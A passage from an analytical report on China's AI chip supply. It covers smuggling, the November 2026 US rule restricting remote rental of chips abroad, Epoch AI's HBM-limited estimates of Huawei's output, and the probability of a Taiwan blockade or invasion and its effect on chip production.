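Public records show that such a total is hard to confirm. Reuters reviewed internal documents of Megaspeed, the company Alice Huang used to run, that describe about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that the sum includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it doesn't show how many chips were bought. The documents often mention a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which had agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing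 capacity through 2028. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Reuters also found up to $270 million of AI servers in a Chinese registry of equipment used to secure loans, all listed by firms linked to Alice Huang's family and associates. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) says the filings don't show whether the chips were barred or when they entered China. One entry lists 1,024 graphics processors with a total computing power of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), or about 0.97 each. That is close to the 16-bit speed of the H100 and H800, which is 0.99, and more than six times the H20's. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so these chips could have been either smuggled or bought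 legally.

Black-market prices give a more current signal. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that the price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million on the Chinese black market. A rising price shows that smuggled chips are getting scarcer relative to demand, but the number being smuggled could still be growing.

### Renting chips abroad

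The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could legally rent the chips from a foreign data centre that had bought them.

ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary rented more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. That customer provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

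Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was reviewing such rentals by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Nvidia had also begun to impose its own limits. Downing describes a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for its cloud partners.

BIS's authority over rentals was doubtful. Export law traditionally covers the movement of goods, and no goods move when someone logs in to a remote computer, as Gear Live points out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority, but the Senate had not voted on it by the summer.

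### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

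The rule restricts remote access to advanced chips by controlling shipments of the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A seller needs a licence to ship them anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based there. Some summaries say the rule treats remote access as an export, but it regulates how the shipped chips will be used, so BIS doesn't have to claim authority over remote access itself.

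"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway come to about six times that. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large cluster between two linked buildings.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would be diverted, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia while a local competitor has to apply for a licence.

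Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". An operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips needs to avoid those restrictions, but one that has all the chips it needs might risk them.

The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. The scope of that exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

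SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the December article. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting a chip costs about $26,000 a year, so that sum would rent about 480,000 chips for one year or 120,000 for four. If they were B200s, 120,000 chips would equal about 300,000 H100e. Some of the delayed deals may still get licences.

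The rule should hardly change world production of AI chips, because memory is scarce and other customers will take the chips that Chinese companies can't rent. It mainly changes who uses the chips, so it matters for forecasting China's computing power but not for forecasting production.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run their finished models abroad. Training a leading model takes thousands of closely linked chips, far above the threshold, but a company can serve users from many separate sites with 300 B200s each. The best chips in China would then go to training, and black-market prices would probably rise further.

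### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Huang has said for years that leaving China to its own suppliers harms the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly warned that the January 2025 rule, which would have rationed AI chips worldwide, could lead other countries to adopt a rival set of chips and software led by China. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

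According to the comment on ChinaTalk, running models will account for most of the future demand for AI chips. If Nvidia can't sell chips for this in China, Huawei and its competitors earn the money and can spend it on developing better training chips. Later events offer some support. James reported in August that Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market by the time the H200 arrived, and that Beijing felt able to turn away most of the H200s it was offered.

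Supporters of the controls point to the gap in supply. By IFP's estimate, one year's allowance of H200s would have given Chinese laboratories four times the computing power that China could make for itself in 2026. To get foreign chips, Chinese companies have also used billions of dollars of rentals in Norway and South-East Asia and more than a gigawatt of smuggled hardware. They would have had little reason to do so if Huawei could have sold them enough good chips. A large market share is weak evidence of quality when the main competitor has been shut out.

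The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many China can make. If Huawei already sells every chip it can produce, banning the H200 would add few sales, although higher prices may help Huawei pay for new factories. The critics' argument is strongest when Chinese factories have spare capacity, and they did not seem to have any in 2026.

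The effect of export controls also depends on how far ahead one looks. As an invented example, suppose China makes 300,000 H100e in the first year. With open trade, it imports 2 million H100e a year and its own output grows by 50 per cent a year. With controls, it gets only 300,000 a year from abroad, but its own output grows faster. The table shows the running total of chips China would have under each assumption.

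| Total after | Open trade | Controls, output grows 70% a year | Controls, output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| 4 years | 10.4 million | 4.4 million | 5.7 million |
| 6 years | 18.2 million | 11.7 million | 20.7 million |
| 8 years | 30.8 million | 31.9 million | 78.9 million |

In this example, the controls leave China with fewer chips for at least five years, even if they double its growth rate. China would take longer to catch up if imports under open trade also grew. The controls therefore very probably reduce China's computing power in the 2020s, and the main disagreement is about the 2030s. Controls on chipmaking machines matter most for that decade because they largely determine whether Chinese output can double every year.

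Settling the dispute would require knowing how much Chinese chipmakers would have invested if Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips while the machine controls stayed the same. No period so far has come close to those conditions. The H20 ban lasted about three months, less time than it takes to make a chip. When Washington allowed the H200, Beijing blocked most of the sales, which kept the market reserved for Chinese suppliers. China had also subsidised its chip industry heavily for years before October 2022, so its investment since then can't all be a response to the controls.

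Licensed sales and large rentals shrank at almost the same time in November 2026, which provides a partial test. If the critics are right, Chinese chipmakers should order more equipment in 2027 and produce more chips in 2028 and 2029 than analysts forecast before November. If machines and memory are the limit, the lost supply should mostly raise the price of Chinese chips, with little change in how many the factories make.

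## How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and an average Nvidia chip is more than six times as fast. Huawei's output therefore comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Huawei can get enough logic dies to make more chips, but it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

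### Huawei's 2026 output by memory source

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR probably has slower memory, similar to the kind in phones. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill involves many calculations for each piece of data read from memory, so slow memory reduces its speed less. The 950DT has HBM and is for training and decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer. Huawei is also still making the 910C, its main chip of 2025.

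Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip Huawei can make from the memory available for it.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
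| **Huawei total** | | **1.5 million** | **0.59** | **880,000** |
| **Nvidia total** | | **5.9 million** | **3.9** | **23 million** |

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Epoch's total of 880,000 implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100. Last year's 910C therefore counts for more than this year's Ascend 950, partly because the 910C's logic dies are two-thirds larger.

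Chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14 per cent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Chips with foreign HBM provide 43 per cent, and the 950PRs, which have no HBM, provide the other 43 per cent. A forecast that left out either of the two larger groups would lose nearly half of Epoch's total, which may help explain why IFP's March estimate for the whole of China, about 250,000 H200-equivalents, was so much lower.

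The type of memory in the 950PR is uncertain. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* describes it as locally produced HBM. Epoch thinks it is something slower, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. If it were HBM, China would be making about five times as much HBM as Epoch estimates, which seems unlikely given the low yields Chinese factories were still getting in October.

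Huawei's shipments so far are consistent with the total of 1.5 million. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship 62 per cent more in the second half than in the first. In 2025 its shipments rose by about that much between the two halves, from a little over 300,000 to roughly 500,000.

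### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM by the time US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch estimates how much was left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks. At 16 GB each, that is 166 million GB.
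- In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each. Those chips contain 97 million GB. With a packaging yield of 80 per cent, making them used up 122 million GB.
- That leaves about 45 million GB. Each good 910C uses 160 GB (128 ÷ 0.8), so the remaining memory is enough for 280,000 chips.

Epoch then adds 150,000 910Cs because memory smuggled in 2025 had saved that much of the stockpile.

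The remaining stockpile is a small difference between two large estimates, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. Huawei could make 410,000 chips from what was left if it had received 90 per cent of the stacks, but only 150,000 if it had received 70 per cent.

The smuggling estimate is even weaker, and Epoch calls it highly speculative. Epoch takes the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treats sales above the usual level as smuggled HBM, and converts those sales to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, though they thought there could be others.

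Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile in 2026. To keep its output from falling in 2027, Huawei will need to replace 340,000 H100e of 910Cs with chips that use other memory.

### CXMT's HBM

Most of the replacement will have to come from CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. It was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch treats these figures as year-end rates and assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip.

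These two adjustments cut Epoch's estimate for 2026 to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A chip finished in December contains memory from a wafer started in July or earlier. If CXMT's rate rises steadily through the year, it starts only about 86,000 HBM wafers from January to July, compared with 360,000 for a full year at 30,000 a month. The chips finished in 2026 also use some wafers from late 2025, when CXMT made very little HBM.

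Reports since August suggest that CXMT is on schedule but has low yields. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put yields at 20 to 30 per cent in October. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives yields of 30 per cent for making the dies and 70 per cent for stacking them, or 21 per cent overall. The stacks have eight layers, and their speed is closer to that of HBM3, the previous generation.

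SK Hynix's yield is roughly 70 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). If both companies fit the same amount of memory on a wafer, CXMT gets between 30 and 43 per cent as much working HBM from each wafer. Yield is as important to a forecast as the number of wafers, because CXMT would double its HBM output without new factory space if it raised its yield from 21 to 42 per cent.

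The start date for mass production is also uncertain. HardverFokusz.hu gives the end of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says it could be 2027.

CXMT has plenty of money to expand. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times the figure a year earlier (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Part of that growth came from higher prices for ordinary DRAM, which give CXMT, like SK Hynix, less reason to move wafers to HBM. Pressure from the Chinese government may affect that decision more than profit does.

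### SMIC's logic dies

SMIC makes the logic dies for the Ascend 950 on N+3, a 7 nm-class process that uses only DUV lithography. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which is also made on N+3. The teardown found that SMIC had improved its transistor density but was still well behind foreign manufacturers in energy efficiency.

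Chinese companies are trying to develop their own advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI thinks these probably won't be available until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at about the 5 nm class for the rest of the decade.

SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this a conservative estimate. If the later figures are also year-end rates, the average for 2026 is about 52,500 wafers a month.

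About 137 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer. Epoch gives an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone dies work. At the same defect rate, about 35 per cent of the larger Ascend dies would work. Each chip uses two dies, so with a packaging yield of 80 per cent, a wafer would provide about 19 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate would need 56,000 wafers a year, or fewer than 5,000 a month, which is about 9 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity.

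Huawei's phones probably use more of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). If each processor had a die of 137 mm², the size of one recent model, they would have used around 9,000 wafers a month. That would leave most of the capacity for Cambricon and other customers.

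If SMIC had used all its advanced wafers for Ascend 950s in 2026 and Huawei had unlimited memory, Huawei could have made about 12 million chips. These would be equivalent to 6 million H100s, about a quarter of Nvidia's output. Completely ending the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would therefore help Huawei greatly, but would not bring it level with Nvidia.

Huawei also had more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. According to Epoch AI, it ordered them through a front company. Each 910C uses two dies, so this stock was enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by mid-2026. For 2025, they counted enough dies from TSMC and SMIC for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips because it was short of HBM. IDC later put the year's shipments at 812,000, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

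Not everyone agrees that logic is plentiful. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained. SMIC's accounts do little to settle this. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), but the AI-related products its co-chief executive mentioned were power, memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes. Even if the die yield for the Ascend 950 were 10 per cent instead of 35, Huawei would need about 16,000 wafers a month, less than a third of SMIC's advanced capacity. Memory would remain the limit unless SMIC's real capacity is also much smaller than SemiAnalysis estimates.

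Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Some reports suggested that these factories could together make more than SMIC by 2026.

### 2027 and 2028 with Chinese memory

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, if it used only Chinese HBM, with no stockpile, no smuggling and no chips like the 950PR. Epoch divides the gap into three factors: the number of wafers used for HBM, the usable HBM made from each wafer, and the computing power that chips provide per gigabyte of HBM. The first row of the table combines the first two factors, and multiplying it by the third gives Nvidia's total advantage.

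| With Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Huawei's output | 0.12 million H100e | about 1 million H100e |
| Nvidia's output | 23 million H100e | nearly 100 million H100e |

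Huawei's memory shortage eases quickly because CXMT's memory output is growing from almost nothing. Over the same period, Nvidia moves to chips that do much more computing per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies to use the same amount of memory, and SMIC's wafer supply might limit production.

Huawei's output would reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic. This figure is more relevant for running models for a few users at a time, while the 1 per cent figure for arithmetic is more relevant for training.

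The 2028 forecast also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, which it hasn't finalised. Epoch assumes 256 GB per chip, because Nvidia is reportedly considering cuts from the original plan of about 1,000 GB. Under the original plan, Nvidia could make only a quarter as many chips, and its lead would shrink from 100 times to about 25 times. Epoch finds a gap of more than 20 times across its whole range of assumptions.

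The 1 per cent figure is a low estimate of Huawei's output, since Huawei won't limit itself to Chinese HBM. If it also made a million chips a year with ordinary memory and the speed planned for the Ascend 960, its total in 2028 would double to about 2 million H100e. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories, its total would reach 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. That memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

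Huawei's output may hardly grow in 2027. Under the CXMT schedule above, chips finished that year would use three to four times as many HBM wafers as those finished in 2026. With the same yield and the same chip, that would be enough for 360,000 to 480,000 H100e. Another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to between 740,000 and 860,000 H100e, slightly below the 2026 total. Better yields at CXMT would raise the total, and around 1 million H100e seems reasonable.

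Huawei's new launch schedule does little to change this. *华为全联接大会* (董静, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, and said the chip would be twice as fast as the 950. Epoch had expected Nvidia's lead per chip to widen to 17.5 times in 2027, comparing Rubin with the Ascend 950. If the 960DT launches on the new schedule, the ratio will be about 9.

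Huawei's Ascend 960DT has 288 GB of memory, according to *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026), three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. A million gigabytes of working HBM is enough for 10,400 of those 950DTs, which provide 5,300 H100e of computing power, or for 3,500 of the 960DTs, which provide 3,500 H100e. As long as memory is the limit, a faster switch to the 960DT would give Huawei better chips but less total computing power. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at an event in September that its supply could not keep up with demand.

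### An optimistic case for 2030

By 2030, CXMT could be using ten times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, and other Chinese memory makers should be producing HBM too. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030.

Epoch AI tests a higher figure of 2 million wafers a month, with 30 per cent used for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. With 1.4 million wafers a month and the same other assumptions, Huawei would make 8 to 13 million. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after 2028. If it grew by 40 per cent a year, Huawei would make only 6 to 9 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2030, even in the optimistic case of 2 million wafers a month.

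Epoch's calculation assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 that year and that the chip will be eight times as fast as the 950, though Huawei has not published the 980's specifications. Most of that gain would have to come from putting more silicon in each package, because SMIC's next process, N+4, is only about 20 per cent denser than N+3.

Logic could then become the limit. If the gain came only from density and area, each Ascend 980 would need about 5,300 mm² of logic, nearly seven times as much as the 950. Even if half the dies worked, 12 to 18 million H100e would take 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be about that large in 2027. Better designs could reduce the number of wafers, but Huawei would need SMIC or its own factories to expand a great deal, and phones and other AI chips need wafers too. The optimistic case therefore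 depends on China making more logic as well as more memory.

### Linked systems and stacked logic

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can connect up to 8,192 Ascend chips, or about 4,100 H100e. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s provides about 180 H100e.

These systems connect their chips differently from Nvidia's rack, in which all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei connects its chips in groups of 64, then groups of 1,024, then the full system. Chips in different groups share links, which can become congested. How well the system performs therefore depends on whether software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

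Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store, and most messages between chips are tiny. Training on Ascend chips has been harder. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge the SuperPoD.

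Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 linked systems, according to 董静. Few of them can be full-size SuperPoDs, because 1,000 of those would contain 8.2 million chips, more than five years of production at the 2026 rate. The version Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips. According to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026), Huawei's next system, for the Ascend 960, places optical connections next to the chips and is meant for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Better links can get more work out of each chip, but a production forecast should not count them as extra chips.

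Huawei's plan for the 2030s is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei says the first phone processor to use it, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre. The company hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 while still using 5 nm-class transistors.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. In Epoch's example, 70 per cent of 137 mm² phone dies work, so about half of all two-layer stacks have two good layers. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² AI dies work, so fewer than 2 per cent of stacks have two good layers. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but they still have to throw away the bad dies.

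China has some advantages in stacking logic. Its packaging industry is large, the memory maker YMTC already uses a similar bonding method, and export controls don't cover many of the necessary tools. Still, the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using layers made on a much denser 1.6 nm-class process.

### Why a large share at home can be a small share of the world

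Forecasts of China's share of its own AI chip market look much better for China than these production estimates do. The table combines IDC's counts with forecasts by the investment firms Bernstein and Morgan Stanley.

| Estimate | Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | All Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 | Chips shipped | 20% | 55% | 41% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | Chips shipped | 28% | 34% | at least 47% |
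| Bernstein, forecast for 2026 | Market share | about 50% | 8% | up to 80% |
| Bernstein, forecast for 2028 | Sales | – | – | 93% |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for 2030 | Market share | – | – | 86% |

The first-half figures are far from Bernstein's forecast for 2026, which TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported in December 2025. Part of the difference may come from what each firm counts. Reports of Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's share in 2025 also differ, with TMTPost giving 54 per cent and ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) giving about 40 per cent.

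IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 is also puzzling, because licensed H200 deliveries were negligible in that period. Most must have been older stock, weaker chips that need no licence, or smuggled chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products it counted. Shares of units are therefore a poor guide to shares of computing power. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market by July, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

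China's share of its own market rises when its factories make more chips, but also when imports fall. If China imported no chips, its share would be 100 per cent however few it made.

Epoch's estimate for 2028 assumes that Huawei will get about two-thirds of China's HBM. If other Chinese designers' chips provided as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's, China as a whole would make about 1.5 million H100e that year with its own HBM. If it also imported 155,000 H200s, the average estimate given earlier for 2027, Chinese chips would make up about 90 per cent of the new computing power installed in China, but China's production would be only 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's.

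Other Chinese designers are growing, but many depend on the same memory as Huawei. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026, and Cambricon had 5 per cent. Cambricon's share was about 100,000 chips, compared with 116,000 in all of 2025. EconoTimes reports that both companies received samples of CXMT's HBM3E in October. If they get more of CXMT's HBM, Huawei gets less and China's total changes little, but they would add to the total if they found other memory. MERICS, a German think tank on China, reports that Chinese memory makers are looking into replacing HBM with large amounts of ordinary DDR5.

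Forecasts in dollars are more optimistic than Epoch's, but they still don't imply a large share of the world's computing power. Bernstein expects Chinese firms to supply $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than the $88 billion that Chinese buyers will want, according to Aigazine, a minor site. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT, $91 billion would buy 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's prices may be lower. It expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which is about $13,600 per H100e if its output matches Epoch's forecast. At that price, $91 billion would buy 6.7 million H100e. These estimates equal 2 to 7 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, and falling prices could raise that share somewhat.

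Morgan Stanley's forecast is smaller. According to Wccftech, the bank expects the Chinese market to be worth $67 billion in 2030, and 86 per cent of that is $58 billion. Nvidia earned almost twice that $58 billion from AI computing products in nine months of 2025.

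## How likely is a Taiwan crisis, and how much production would it remove?

The chance of a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in 2027 is perhaps 3 per cent, but the risk probably rises from 2028. TSMC packages nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a six-month stoppage there would reduce Nvidia's production by about 2.7 million chips, almost half of its 2026 output, even if the factories restarted immediately afterwards.

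### How production would stop, and for how long

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would inspect vessels bound for Taiwan and turn some of them back. The chip factories' first problem would probably be electricity. Taiwan generates 48 per cent of its power from natural gas and 38 per cent from coal, imports nearly all of both fuels, and reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply of gas (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *If China Attacks Taiwan*). If the gas ran out, the other power stations could supply about half the usual electricity. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's power, so the government could keep TSMC's factories running for a while by rationing electricity to everyone else.

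Exports could stop even if the coast guard let them through, because finished AI chips mostly leave by air and insurers might cancel war-risk cover for planes as well as ships. Greitens and colleagues consider a quarantine of several weeks that ends after American warships escort merchant ships into port. They think a short quarantine would affect the rest of the world about as much as a typhoon does, because companies hold several weeks' stock of chips.

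In a blockade, China's military would close Taiwan's ports and airspace by force. Chips could not leave, and the factories would run short of imported gases, chemicals and spare parts. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for lithography, comes mostly from Japan and keeps for only months. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects global chip inventories to run out within weeks, and says exports could take months to restart if the factories had stood idle. Chipmaking machines normally run day and night, so after a long shutdown engineers have to clean, recalibrate and test them. Many half-finished wafers would also have spoiled.

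A blockade might not last six months, but even a three-month blockade followed by a slow restart could remove almost six months of production. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024), in a survey for the think tank CSIS, asked 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts how long Taiwan could hold out without much American military help. The most common answer was one to three months, and fewer than 30 per cent of either group expected Taiwan to last longer than three.

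An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks. Bloomberg Economics notes that many of Taiwan's military targets are near economic hubs, so even accurate missiles might damage chip factories. China could also cut undersea cables, and engineers might refuse to work under attack.

The speed of recovery after an invasion would depend on how many machines survived. Chipmakers will have about 365 EUV lithography machines at the end of 2026. If half are in Taiwan and an invasion destroyed them, replacing them would take almost all of ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028. TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory in Taiwan even in peacetime, so three years is an optimistic estimate for returning to full production.

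Earthquakes and power failures are far more common than any of these events, but they usually stop production only briefly. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines running again within ten hours. The much more destructive earthquake of September 1999 cut power for days to the factories in Hsinchu, which took around two weeks to recover.

In the 27 years since then, no natural disaster has stopped TSMC's main factories for a month. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have not yet happened, gives a yearly probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (27 + 2), or about 3 per cent. That is probably too high for a stoppage across the whole company, because TSMC's factories are spread over Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan.

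### Published probabilities

In October 2026, US officials considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report. China's president, Xi Jinping, told his military to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has slowed its preparations. Only two active members remain on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, had argued in March that the purges made an attack unlikely.

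Beijing also wants to see the result of Taiwan's election in January 2028, which some Chinese officials hope will produce a friendlier government. The US officials expect the risk to rise after the election if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) wins again, but none of these judgements is quantified.

Other sources do give numbers. In *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, Kavanagh (2025) surveyed 51 US-based experts for the think tank Defense Priorities. The research firm Continuum Economics published its own estimates for 2027 in *Taiwan* (2026).

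Forecasting platforms combine the predictions of many people. By November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) on Metaculus, but only 90 had answered *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question about the next six months. Traders bet play money on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*.

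| Source | Date of answer | Event and period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2023 | Blockade with heavy use of force within five years, if Beijing wants immediate unification | About 80% of experts say likely |
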